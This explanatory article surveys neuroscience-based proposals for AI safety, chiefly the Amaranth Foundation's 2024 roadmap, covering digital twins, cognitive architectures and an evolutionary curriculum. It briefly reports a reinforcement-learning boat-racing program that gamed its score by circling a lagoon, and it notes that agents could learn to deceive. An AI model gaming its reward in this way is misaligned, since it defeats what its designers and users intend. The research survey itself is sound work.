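# Neuroscience research roadmaps for AI safety since 2024

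## How neuroscience came to be proposed as a route to AI safety

NeuroAI research uses neuroscience to build or understand artificial intelligence, and AI to understand brains. For most of the field's history, researchers wanted more capable machines or a better account of the brain. Since 2024, several groups have published plans to make AI systems safer using brain recordings, maps of neural wiring and neuroscience laboratory methods. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) catalogued and assessed many such ideas. The Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic funder, led the project. The idea of using neuroscience for AI safety is older than this roadmap, and came from two rather separate groups, neuroscientists who worked on AI and safety researchers who read neuroscience.

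### What safety researchers try to prevent

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from doing harm. Some harms already occur, such as those from biased policing software and faked images. Others could come from future systems that act with little supervision. Criminals or states could misuse such a system, its designers could give it a badly stated objective, or people could lose control of it while it pursued goals at odds with theirs. Technical safety research covers the engineering side of these problems, not law and policy. *Alignment* means getting a system to pursue the goals people actually want it to pursue.

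In 2018 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided the technical problems of AI safety into robustness, specification and assurance. Mineault and colleagues later adopted these categories for neuroscience.

Robustness is the ability to cope with unexpected inputs. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors took a photograph of a panda that a vision network labelled correctly and changed the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network then labelled the image "gibbon" with near-total confidence. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Robustness also includes a system's ability to estimate its own uncertainty, so that it can slow down or ask for help in an unfamiliar situation.

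Specification means stating the intended goal. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, in which the program tries different actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a reward its designers have defined. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. It found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race.

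Assurance means checking that a system works as intended, before and after its release. It includes interpretability, the attempt to use a network's internal activity to work out what the network is computing.

Brains are relevant to several problems in AI safety. Tiny changes to a picture rarely fool people, and people tend to understand what a speaker means even when the wording is loose. Neuroscientists have also spent decades trying to understand networks of cells that nobody designed, and engineers who look inside a trained model face a roughly similar task. However, the same work on robustness can be described as safety research or as ordinary product improvement, depending on who describes it, because a car that copes with strange road conditions is both safer and easier to sell.

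### Marr's levels

Anyone who wants to copy something from the brain has to decide how much detail to copy. Neuroscientists usually describe the options using three levels from David Marr, who studied vision in the 1970s. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses to solve it, and the implementation level is the physical material that carries out the procedure.

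Depth perception illustrates the distinction. Two eyes a distance *B* apart receive images in which the same point appears in slightly different places. For two parallel cameras with the same separation and focal length *f*, a point that shifts by *d* between the images is at a distance *Z* = *fB*/*d*, so near things shift more than far ones. At the computational level, the task is to recover *Z* from the two flat images. The hard part is matching each point in the left image to the corresponding point in the right.

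Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for this in 1976. It starts with every candidate match. Neighbouring candidates at similar depths strengthen each other, because most surfaces are smooth, while rival matches for the same speck weaken each other. This repeats until the pattern settles. At the implementation level, the same procedure could run on cells in the visual cortex or on a silicon chip.

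Choosing the level at which to copy the brain for AI safety is a bet about which level contains its useful properties. Mineault and colleagues doubt that any single level is enough. They estimate that a biophysically detailed simulation of the whole brain is probably many years away, and it would use computing power very inefficiently. Copying only the brain's goals or algorithms seems to need less computing power, but nobody can yet predict which properties matter, and the copy might leave out the detail that made the brain robust.

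### Two purposes in 2017

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, trained as a neuroscientist, and the company produced one of the best-known statements of how studying the brain could help AI. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argued that the space of possible designs for a general intelligence is vast and that probably very few of them work. The human brain is the only existing proof that any design does, so they considered it a sensible place to look.

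They thought neuroscience could help AI in two ways, by suggesting new algorithms and by validating existing ones. If neuroscientists find that an underperforming engineering method is central to how the brain works, more effort on that method is probably worthwhile. Their historical examples support the claim fairly well. Recordings from single cells in the mammalian visual cortex inspired the filtering and pooling steps of convolutional networks, the standard image-recognition design of the time. Experiments on animal conditioning shaped temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the gap between one prediction and the next without waiting for the final reward. Theories of how the hippocampus replays memories inspired "experience replay", a key part of the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games.

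Hassabis and colleagues aimed throughout to improve AI's capabilities. They wanted ideas that would "accelerate and guide AI research", and they looked for them at Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, treating the physical details of the brain as less relevant. They also proposed "virtual brain analytics", which meant studying artificial networks with counterparts of neuroscientists' tools: recording from single units, imaging the whole network, and damaging parts of it to see what fails. They added that AI researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they know every component of the system and can manipulate each one. A safety researcher would now class this proposal as assurance, but Hassabis and colleagues expected it to become a routine part of developing better algorithms.

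Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay started from the problem of AI safety. Their short paper *Mammalian Value Systems*, circulated in 2016 and published in 2017, rests on the premise that an agent's intelligence is separable from its goals. A very capable machine could therefore have almost any goals, so somebody has to specify good ones. Human values are hard to describe because they are bound up with culture and argument. Sarma and Hay suggested starting with affective neuroscience, the study of emotion in the brain. Jaak Panksepp, a founder of that field, had identified seven emotional systems that mammals share, including fear, care, play and rage. Sarma and Hay viewed human values as an old mammalian inheritance, together with what human cognition and then thousands of years of culture have built on it. A machine that had to learn what people value could start from knowledge of that inheritance.

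The proposal was conceptual, with no experiment, and it doesn't explain how drives become values. Mammals have drives for rage as well as care, and nobody wants both copied into AI. Sarma and Hay also worried about the reliability of the science, and in a follow-up with Adam Safron they called for a systematic effort to replicate the main findings in the neuropsychology of values before anyone designed AI systems around them. Still, their proposal had already shifted the question from how brains produce intelligence to how they produce motivation.

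### Objectives, learning rules and the bitter lesson

*A Deep Learning Framework for Neuroscience* (2019), by Blake Richards and a large group of co-authors, supplied a vocabulary that made that question more precise. Its main aim was to explain brains, rather than to advance AI capability or safety. Richards and his co-authors pointed out that people who build an artificial network choose its architecture (the units and how they connect), its objective function (a number that scores how well the network is doing), and its learning rule (how each connection should change), but do not write the finished computation. When the objective is a loss *L* to reduce, the most common rule moves every connection strength *w* a small step downhill, Δ*w* = −η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step. The paper urged neuroscientists to describe brains in the same terms and to spend less effort cataloguing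 what individual neurons respond to.

It is debatable whether a brain has an objective function in this sense. Hassabis and colleagues had already written that the brain does not learn by one global principle of optimisation in a uniform network. A year earlier, Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who would later co-author the Amaranth roadmap, had proposed that evolution built many specific cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex. If he is right, a list of those functions would come close to specifying what an animal wants.

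Meanwhile, the capability argument was weakening. Marblestone describes this change in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk. In the early years of deep learning, the brain was a "North Star" for AI, and he places the peak of optimism at DeepMind's Atari program of 2013. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that simple general methods with enough computing power beat hand-crafted detail, including detail borrowed from brains. By about 2020, many in AI had accepted this. Language models were improving steadily with scale, and their architecture, the transformer, took little from neuroscience.

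Marblestone's answer uses much the same three-part division as Richards and his co-authors. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but know far less about which training signals to use. This argument probably did the most to bring about the change. It lets a neuroscientist who accepts the bitter lesson give up the claim that AI needs the brain to become intelligent, and still hold that studying the brain can help researchers give an intelligent system decent motives. Marblestone cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence.

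### Planning for brain-like AI

AI safety researchers were already discussing the same idea. *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (Berg, 2021) appeared on an online forum for alignment researchers in December 2021, as part of a training programme for newcomers to the field. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned safety researcher, commented on it, and in 2022 he published his own series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for a system that can do most of what human minds do.

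Byrnes's theory divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a mostly innate part that supplies its drives. Unlike the others discussed so far, he studies the brain so that safety researchers will know how to control brain-like AI if someone builds it, rather than to help build it. In a talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series #1*, he made the modest argument that people should plan for any plausible path to AGI, then stated his stronger belief that AI is very likely to end up as brain-like AGI.

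The stronger belief matters because, if large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Marblestone himself thinks Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. According to a summary of Byrnes's revised series, *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he still holds that language models are not AGI, and that a brain-like system would have an explicit reward function whose design is critical for alignment. The modest version requires only a fair chance that somebody will one day build such a system.

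In 2022, neuroscientists who wanted closer ties with AI were still mostly arguing that neuroscience would make AI more capable. Zador, Escola and 25 colleagues, including the prominent deep learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, made this case in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, posted that October and published in a journal the following year. They proposed an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, robotic or simulated, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. The tests would progress roughly in evolutionary order, from worms, flies, fish and rodents to primates. They reasoned that abstract thought is a recent addition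 to very old sensorimotor abilities, so once machines match animals, the remaining step to human intelligence should be fairly small.

They also replied to the common objection that engineers do not study birds to build better planes. They noted that early aviators did study birds, and that airliners do not need to fly through dense foliage or land on a branch. AI researchers do want human-level intelligence, so they have reason to study how animals' intelligence works. This reply is convincing for bodies and movement, but less so for language and mathematics, where AI systems have since advanced a long way without first reproducing animal intelligence.

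Safety hardly figures in the paper, apart from a wish that new researchers should have the "ethical tools" to make AI benefit society. But Zador and colleagues complained at length that AI was brittle. A program that beats people at the video game *Breakout* can fail badly when someone changes a few pixels, and a self-driving car may treat an empty plastic bag as an obstacle to avoid at all costs. Two years later Zador, Marblestone and Andreas Tolias, who were among the paper's 27 authors, co-wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which counts this brittleness as a safety problem under the heading of robustness. This was partly relabelling, but in the later paper Mineault and colleagues also stated a preference for approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability.

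### The Foresight workshops

The two groups met in person at workshops on whole brain emulation, the simulation of an entire brain in enough detail to reproduce what that brain does. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology, held the workshops in 2023 and 2024. At the 2023 workshop, led by the philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg, participants compared forecasts for AGI with forecasts for emulation and asked which lines of work a coordinated effort could speed up.

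*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reports on the second meeting, which brought some sixty people to Berkeley, California, in May 2024. This meeting was plainly about safety, and the argument concerned the order in which technologies arrive. If software minds derived from human ones existed by the time AGI did, they might lower the risk from an AGI with alien goals. Forecasters had recently begun to expect AGI sooner, so the organisers wanted approaches that could succeed quickly. Expecting AGI sooner makes a safety plan more urgent, but it also makes it less likely that brain mapping, which is slow, will be ready in time.

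The guests included connectome researchers, who map the wiring of brains, and people from OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of alignment research. Safron, who had previously written with Sarma and Hay, also attended. Patrick Mineault spoke on how large models of neural data might lead to emulation, and Andrew Payne spoke on connectomics and AI safety. Niccolò Zanichelli and Joanne Peng also took part. Six months later, all four were co-authors of the Amaranth roadmap. The roadmap may not have begun in Berkeley, but by the spring of 2024 its co-authors were discussing brains as a safety question at a meeting with alignment researchers.

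### How far the two fields have drifted apart

The new purpose took hold while neuroscience and AI were moving apart. In October 2026 the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter interviewed David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain, Meta Reality Labs and Stanford University, and another of Zador's 27. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is about the "divergent paths" of the two fields. According to the magazine's caption, the nearer benefit is AI's help to neuroscience, though brains may still hold secrets for AI in the longer term.

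In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra analysed citations between the two literatures and found a growing but narrow connection. Neuroscientists mostly borrow tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers borrow from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte judges that the working principles of recent AI owe surprisingly little to neuroscience. Zador and colleagues had similarly complained in 2022 that AI researchers who did take guidance from neuroscience often relied on findings that were decades old.

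Two commentaries listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page argue that the influence was larger. The first points to the rising number of brain-inspired AI papers and to design choices in current AI that parallel supposed properties of the brain. The second argues that citation graphs miss the ideas people carried from one field to the other. The second argument seems stronger, since engineers can arrive at a brain-like design without borrowing it. The fields also exchange some methods. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes neuroscientists who increasingly care about prediction and machine-learning researchers who increasingly want causal explanations, with each group adopting the other's techniques.

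The older purpose remains. Adam and Aimone (2026) published a NeuroAI research roadmap with the stated aims of overcoming the limitations of current AI and deepening the understanding of biological computation. Safety is now a second reason to fund and do this work.

The drift both weakens and supports the case for the safety proposals. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian of science Matthew Cobb said that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". If he is right, researchers can't assume that a discovery about brains applies to a language model and must show that it does in each case. But if AI already worked like a brain, studying brains would offer little to improve it. The case for the proposals depends on brains having properties that current AI lacks, and on neuroscientists being able to say where those properties come from.

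An essay in The Transmitter argues for studying brains to make AI safer. It concedes that people are not inherently safe, but argues that engineers could pick out the useful computations without copying the whole brain. So far they mostly cannot do this. According to the essay, it is still poorly understood why people resist adversarial examples, how brains balance competing rewards, and how one person simulates another's mind well enough to cooperate. To fill these gaps, the essay proposes neuroscience on a much larger scale.

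## The Amaranth Foundation's 2024 roadmap

Mineault and colleagues posted *NeuroAI for AI Safety* in November 2024, along with a shorter summary on an online forum for AI safety researchers. Most of the proposals already existed in some form, often only as white papers, blog posts or short talks. The team wanted to collect them, fill in the missing detail and judge whether each could work. They planned a technical overview, but it grew to a hundred pages because the relevant research was spread across communities that had little to do with one another.

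### Authors, readers and method

Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and Joanne Peng are the lead authors. Mineault, the foundation's NeuroAI lead, studied visual processing for his doctorate and, according to The Transmitter, worked at Meta on systems for typing by thought. The forum summary lists eleven other authors, including Marblestone, Payne and Tolias. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, commented on an early version.

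The roadmap is meant for neuroscientists, who needed to know which safety problems their work might help with, and for funders of safety research, who needed to know what to pay for and whether it could arrive in time. It concedes that neuroscience has so far moved far too slowly to influence AI.

The roadmap examines each proposal in roughly the same steps. It first specifies the proposal, which for the vaguer ideas meant working out details nobody had written down. It then explains how the proposal might reduce risk and why neuroscience is relevant. Next, it assesses feasibility, including which animals, brain areas and recording methods the work requires, and how much data. For example, it calculates that mapping every connection in a human brain would require about 50,000 of the fastest electron microscopes running in parallel to finish the imaging within a decade. Finally, it identifies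 gaps and recommends work to fill them.

The chapters vary a good deal in rigour. For the chapter on sensory systems, the team fitted curves to published results, ran their own simulations, and concluded that the direct route from neural data to robust networks looked "rather narrow". Anthony Zador wrote the chapter on an evolutionary curriculum himself, and it is a pitch rather than an assessment, since its evaluation consists mostly of what he expects to happen and how he would test it.

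### The proposals

The forum summary lists seven proposals. A later version of the full paper adds Zador as an author and his curriculum as an eighth proposal. The table uses DeepMind's categories to show which safety problems each proposal mainly addresses.

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Safety category |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory digital twins | Train networks to predict the responses of sensory neurons, then find out what makes those responses robust | Robustness |
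| Embodied digital twins | Simulate brain activity, body and surroundings, using recordings and behaviour | Robustness, specification |
| Biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and the properties of its cells | Robustness, specification |
| Cognitive architectures | Build modular models of human reasoning from behavioural data | Robustness, specification, assurance |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Use human brain activity as an extra training signal for AI | Robustness, specification |
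| Evolutionary curriculum | Train agents on tasks in roughly the order in which animals evolved the abilities | Robustness, specification |
| Loss and reward functions | Infer what brains learn to pursue, and adapt the suitable parts | Specification |
| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | Apply tools for studying brains to artificial networks | Assurance |

Most of these approaches depend on better brain recordings or wiring maps. Cognitive architectures rely mainly on human behaviour and the evolutionary curriculum mainly on simulated environments, so both depend much less on such recordings and maps.

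### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a formal theory of how a mind represents what it knows, updates that knowledge, reasons and acts. Programmers build one from separate modules, such as perception, memory and planning, with clear interfaces between them so that engineers can check each module individually. In the roadmap's chapter on cognitive architectures, Eli Bingham and five co-authors complain that AI developers keep whichever model scores best on current tests, and that the ability to build powerful systems has grown faster than the ability to predict how they fail.

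Experts built the earlier architectures by hand, and each covered only a few psychological effects. The hardest part to formalise is people's inductive biases, the assumptions a learner brings to a situation before seeing much data. For example, people assume that a hidden object still exists and that solid things do not pass through each other. Such assumptions let them learn from a few examples and explore without getting hurt. Bingham and his co-authors propose capturing these biases indirectly, by assembling a large collection of tasks, recording how people perform them, and training models on the results. A model that behaves like a person across enough tasks should have learned the biases behind that behaviour.

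The models' explanations would take the form of probabilistic programs, computer programs in which some steps are random draws. A researcher can run such a program forwards to simulate behaviour, or backwards to infer the hidden causes of observed behaviour. The backward step uses Bayes' rule, *P*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*), where *h* is a hypothesis and *d* the data. Suppose half of all people prefer oranges to apples, those people take an orange 90% of the time, and everyone else takes one 20% of the time. If someone takes an orange, the probability that they prefer oranges is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. A longer program might also include what the person believes is in the fruit bowl.

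The plan calls for three large trained models:

- A behavioural model predicts what people will do in a given task, so that researchers need not run a new experiment for every hypothesis.
- A cognitive model takes the task and the behaviour and writes a probabilistic program that could explain them, which specialists now do by hand.
- An inference model approximates the Bayesian calculation, because the exact answer is out of reach for most programs of realistic size.

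The inference model should also reproduce the kinds of compromises people make. Bingham and his co-authors favour a theory called resource rationality, according to which people draw the best conclusions their limited time and mental effort allow. They also want a new programming language in which a program could call a language model as a component.

The evidence so far covers only parts of the plan. Small systems with built-in human-like biases have matched people on particular reasoning tasks. One group trained models on a large set of human decisions about risk, and another fine-tuned a language model on data from 160 psychology tasks. These models could predict human behaviour across many kinds of experiments. Bingham and his co-authors still consider the existing data insufficient, partly because most experiments repeat the same situation many times, while a safe system has to cope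 with changing circumstances. None of these results shows that a complete architecture would be safer than an ordinary AI system.

They nevertheless believe that current technology is good enough to build one. The main risks they see are the cost of the data, the computing power, and a software project on the scale of PyTorch, the deep learning library. The plan needs all three parts to succeed. They take some comfort in the risks being mostly independent, but if three independent steps each had a 70% chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding would be only 34%.

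Modularity may also provide less assurance than the chapter claims. An engineer can read a short program that calls a language model and still learn little about what happens inside the model. Bingham and his co-authors also suggest tasks on which people far outperform AI, and in 2024 their examples included ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on coloured grids. AI systems have since caught up on many tests that were hard for them then, so a gap in scores may only mean that a model released a year later would close it.

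### The evolutionary curriculum

Zador starts from "alien errors", his term for mistakes that no person or animal would make. For example, an image classifier may label a cow on sand as a camel because it has learned to give too much weight to the background. Engineers can fix any single alien error but cannot foresee them all. Zador argues that the public would reject a self-driving car that occasionally swerved to hit a child playing in a yard, even if it was safer than human drivers overall.

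Zador attributes animals' better judgement to the order in which their abilities evolved. Their visual systems had to pick out predators, prey and mates against changing backgrounds long before people used vision to label still photographs. He would therefore train artificial agents first on movement and simple sensing, then on combining several senses, then on chasing and escaping, and later on cooperation and tool use. Each generation would build on what the previous one had learned.

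The "genomic bottleneck" links one generation to the next. A human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, while a complete list of the brain's connections might take 10¹⁵ bits. At two bits per nucleotide, the list is more than 100,000 times the genome's capacity, and Zador puts the gap at a factor of a million or more. The genome must therefore encode general rules for wiring a brain. Zador's algorithms imitate this by using a small network to generate the connection strengths of a much larger one. Because the small network has too little capacity to encode quirks, he expects it to keep what is generally useful and lose most of the alien errors.

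He would use gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of training neural networks, instead of waiting for random mutations, and agents could pass on learned abilities directly. He takes only the sequence from evolution, and he uses a simple calculation to show why it could help. Suppose a good design requires *N* yes-or-no choices and only one combination is right. Blind search may have to try 2^*N* combinations. Known waypoints that divide the route into *k* equal stretches reduce this to *k* × 2^(*N*/*k*). With 20 choices, that means about a million attempts without waypoints, or 80 with four waypoints, which divide the route into five stretches.

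Zador acknowledges that this is a vast simplification. It also assumes that the designers know the waypoints and can recognise when an agent has reached one. The history of life suggests a rough order, but the designers still have to turn "escape from predators" into a simulated task with a score. An agent might score well through a trick unrelated to how animals do it.

Zador also thinks the curriculum would help agents balance competing goals. Engineers usually combine several aims in one loss function, such as *L* = β₁*L*₁ + β₂*L*₂ + β₃*L*₃, where the β values set how much each aim counts. In practice, one aim tends to dominate. Animals routinely handle such conflicts. A thirsty zebra, for example, has to decide whether a drink is worth the risk of a crocodile attack. Zador credits natural selection for this ability, since animals that balanced their needs badly left fewer offspring. But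 in a simulation, the designers decide which agents succeed, so they still choose the weights indirectly.

His most ambitious idea is "AI domestication". Dogs became good at reading human social cues partly because dogs and people share mammalian brain circuits for emotion and social behaviour. Agents that had developed through similar stages might likewise share enough with people to cooperate naturally. However, zebras have mammalian brains too, and people never managed to domesticate them. Dogs were also selected over many generations for living with people. A curriculum that includes predation and competition could teach agents to deceive as well as to cooperate.

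The genomic bottleneck is the only part of the proposal for which Zador cites experimental results. Networks generated from a compressed "genome" perform well before further training, and the compression helps them generalise. Under heavy compression, a version that samples connections at random, according to rules about cell types, works better than the fixed version. Zador offers only planned tests for the full curriculum and domestication. One would check whether his agents recognise a cow on a beach, and another would compare how agents and animals weigh rewards against dangers.

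### Whether people are a good model of safety

Mineault and colleagues start their forum summary with the objection that people wage war, reason with systematic biases, favour those close to them and often fail to cooperate across social boundaries. They don't think copying an admirable person would solve the problem. Even identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy that received different inputs might not behave like the original.

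The roadmap proposes copying only selected properties of the human brain, such as robust perception, the capacity for cooperation, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think and want). This works fairly well for perception. Researchers can design a vision network to represent objects the way the cortex does without also giving it traits like ambition or anger, and they can measure its robustness separately from its other properties.

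Social abilities are harder to separate from their drawbacks. Someone who understands what another person believes can use that knowledge to help or deceive them, and loyalty to a group often comes with hostility to outsiders. Nobody knows whether the brain has separate mechanisms for the parts worth copying.

Several of the proposals would also give researchers little opportunity to select which human traits to copy. A detailed simulation of a whole human brain would include whatever produces aggression. A cognitive model that learns from human behaviour will also learn human errors, unless someone removes them from the data. Mineault and colleagues recognise the problem with simulations, calling inherited motives "a double-edged sword". They add that a simulated person only has to be safer than other routes to general AI. That may be true, but it is a different defence from selecting safe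 traits, and it is hard to test before anyone has built either kind of system.

The roadmap does suggest a way to select among motives. If researchers could infer the brain's reward functions, they could screen them and leave out those for aggression and power-seeking. For motives, then, the answer to the objection depends on whether one of the roadmap's more speculative proposals succeeds.

### Recommended projects

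Mineault and colleagues recommend five projects for a coordinated effort within seven years. They think a national laboratory, a non-profit, an ambitious start-up or a focused research organization could run them. The last of these is a time-limited non-profit that builds one scientific tool or dataset. The projects are:

- better devices for recording from many neurons at once, in animals and people
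- large-scale recordings during rich, natural behaviour
- detailed virtual animals with bodies and environments, which could attempt the embodied Turing test and later support an evolutionary curriculum
- reconstruction of the circuits behind robust behaviour, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with simplified neurons
- large general-purpose models of neural activity that cover many species

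They leave three other lines of work to ordinary academic research: using brain data to make AI more robust, improving interpretability tools, and creating benchmarks for human-like representations. Neither list mentions cognitive architectures, although Bingham and his co-authors had asked for a concerted engineering effort on them.

The coordinated projects are mostly tools and datasets, which the roadmap favours because they would speed up neuroscience and medicine even if they did little for AI safety. That makes them a reasonable bet for a funder who cares about all three. The roadmap doesn't estimate how much of the benefit would be to safety, which a funder who cares only about safety would want to know.

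They don't price any of the recommended projects either, though they do discuss the cost of brain wiring maps, or connectomes. Extrapolating from existing electron microscopy, they estimate that a human connectome would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion. Newer methods give each neuron its own molecular label, which could remove most of the human checking that dominates the cost. A mouse connectome might then cost $7 million, after $10 million for equipment, according to one estimate they cite. Two of the co-authors, Marblestone and Payne, later wrote in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that a connectome once projected to cost a billion dollars could soon cost closer to $30 million.

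The schedule is demanding. The number of neurons that researchers can record electrically at once has doubled about every 5.2 years, and Mineault and colleagues think enough money could cut that to two years. Over seven years, the number would then grow about 11 times instead of 2.5 times. They also estimate that the computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months, which would multiply it more than 300 times over the same period. In *Building AI Neuroscience*, Mineault (2026) has since turned to using AI agents to speed up neuroscience by having them read the literature, generate hypotheses and write analysis code.

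### A roadmap built around capability

The NeuroAI roadmap that Adam and Aimone co-wrote takes a different approach. It has more than thirty authors, with Zador listed first, and came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025 for about seventy researchers and programme managers. The three-day meeting took place in Arlington, Virginia, according to an earlier paper of the same title, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026).

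In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) organise their plan around three problems they see in AI: it struggles to act in the physical world, most deployed systems stop learning once training ends, and it uses too much energy and data. They set five-, ten- and twenty-year goals for each problem. They expect a coarse simulation of the mouse brain to be feasible within five years, and they list a working digital twin of the human brain as a twenty-year goal.

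Plans like this go out of date quickly. In the April 2026 version, Zador and colleagues wrote that AI "cannot interact with the physical world". By October they had changed this to "struggles to" and added solving open problems in mathematics to their list of what language models can do.

Safety is a small part of the plan. The April version has one paragraph on "Ethics and safety", in a chapter that is otherwise about training, hardware, shared standards and competition. Zador and colleagues discuss who is liable when robots or prosthetic devices cause harm, whether systems that model emotions might manipulate users, and how regulators could certify machines that keep learning. These are real problems, but they are not closely related to the worry that a capable system might pursue the wrong goals.

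The plan's most developed safety idea concerns robot control. In animals, the spinal cord pulls a hand away from a hot surface without waiting for the cortex, which leaves the cortex free to plan. Zador and colleagues want robots to divide control in a similar way, with lower levels that follow control rules with mathematical safety guarantees and higher levels that learn and adapt. This suits a robot arm, because engineers can measure force and temperature and set limits on them. The equivalent limit is much less clear for a system that acts through language, where harm has no such simple measure.

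Zador's idea of compact genetic programs appears in both roadmaps. In the Amaranth roadmap, he presents it as a way to avoid alien errors and bring AI closer to human values. In the workshop roadmap, he and his colleagues recommend similar structured starting points, mainly because these could make it easier for a system to keep adapting, but also because they could reduce the need for data and retraining. Much of the laboratory work would be the same for both roadmaps' goals.

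## Digital twins of visual cortex

The most concrete proposal in the Amaranth roadmap starts with vision. A *sensory digital twin* is a neural network that learns to predict how recorded neurons respond to any stimulus, including ones the animal never saw. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*, compares it to a flight simulator. Researchers can run experiments on the twin that would take far too long in a living animal, and can continue them after the animal has died.

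Mineault and colleagues want digital twins because animal vision is robust, while artificial vision often isn't. A twin is an artificial network, so researchers can trace how it computes. Neuroscientists have studied V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, for more than seventy years, but Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that 85% of its function was still unexplained.

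### How researchers build a twin

The first step is to record neurons while an animal watches something. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used mice whose neurons carry a protein that glows when the cell is active. They opened a four-millimetre window over the visual cortex, held the mouse's head still above a treadmill and played films on a monitor. A laser microscope scanned thousands of neurons six or seven times a second, and a camera tracked the mouse's eye. In macaques, many groups use electrodes, which detect individual spikes but usually record fewer cells.

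The researchers then train a network with two parts. The *core* turns the image or film into features that all the neurons share. Each neuron has its own *readout*, a list of weights for how strongly each feature drives it. For a stimulus *x*, the predicted response of neuron *n* is roughly *g*(**w**ₙ · φ(*x*)), where φ(*x*) is the core's output, **w**ₙ is the neuron's list of weights, and *g* is a simple function that keeps the prediction positive. In Wang and colleagues' model, each neuron has 512 weights, and its readout uses only the features at the single spot in the image to which that neuron is sensitive.

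Training adjusts the core and the readouts together. The usual loss function treats a neuron's response as a random count. If the model predicts a rate λ and the neuron's response is *r*, the loss is λ − *r* ln λ, which is smallest when λ equals *r*. Wang and colleagues found a 9.6% difference in accuracy between this loss and ordinary squared error.

Next comes a test on stimuli that the researchers kept out of training. Neurons are noisy, and the same cell responds differently each time the same picture appears, so even a perfect model would miss part of the response. The roadmap therefore uses the *fraction of explainable variance explained*, or FEVE:

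FEVE = 1 − (*E* − *N*) / (*V* − *N*)

Here *V* is the variance of the neuron's responses, *N* is the part of *V* due to noise, and *E* is the model's mean squared error. Suppose a neuron's responses have a variance of 10, of which 6 is noise. If the model's error is 7, its FEVE is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Without the noise correction, the model would seem to explain only 30% of the variance.

The most demanding check of a digital twin is to test its predictions in the living animal. In 2019 Edgar Walker and colleagues, Tolias among them, trained a twin of mouse V1 and used it to adjust the pixels of images to maximise the predicted responses of chosen neurons. They then showed the images to the same mice. The synthetic images excited the neurons more than control images did, and many looked quite unlike the simple striped patches that textbooks describe as the best stimulus for V1. Neuroscientists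 call this cycle of recording, modelling and recording again an *inception loop*. A model can do well on ordinary test pictures by exploiting regularities in photographs, but that is much less likely to help it generate a new picture that strongly excites a real neuron.

### From prediction to safety

Mineault and colleagues hope that twins could eventually predict what a person would perceive. An AI agent with such a model could anticipate how a scene looks to the people in it, and would be less likely to misread an instruction that takes human perception for granted. Today's twins predict neural activity, mostly in mice and macaques. Reaching that goal would require moving from animals to people and from neural activity to perception, and no twin has yet done both.

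The twin would also help researchers study how robust perception arises, and some of this work has begun. Neuroscientists have used twins to show how the preferred stimuli of mouse neurons shift with the animal's state, how those neurons combine a detail with its surroundings, and which changes to an image leave a cell's response intact. An intact response is a small-scale kind of robustness, but these results concern single cells in the mouse and don't explain why a whole animal would resist an adversarial example.

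Engineers would then have to copy the mechanism into an AI system, either by training the system to imitate the twin or by working out the principle and writing a new algorithm based on it. Experiments on whether robustness transfers this way have had mixed results so far. Solid evidence supports only the first step, predicting neural responses, and even that depends heavily on the amount of data.

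### How much recording a twin needs

To estimate that amount, Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies and plotted accuracy against recording time. In all three visual areas they looked at, the points followed an S-shaped curve:

FEVE = σ(*a* log *t* + *c*)

Here *t* is the total recording time, *a* sets how steeply accuracy rises, *c* shifts the curve left or right, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. Each doubling of the recording time adds about the same amount of accuracy in the middle of the curve, but less near the top.

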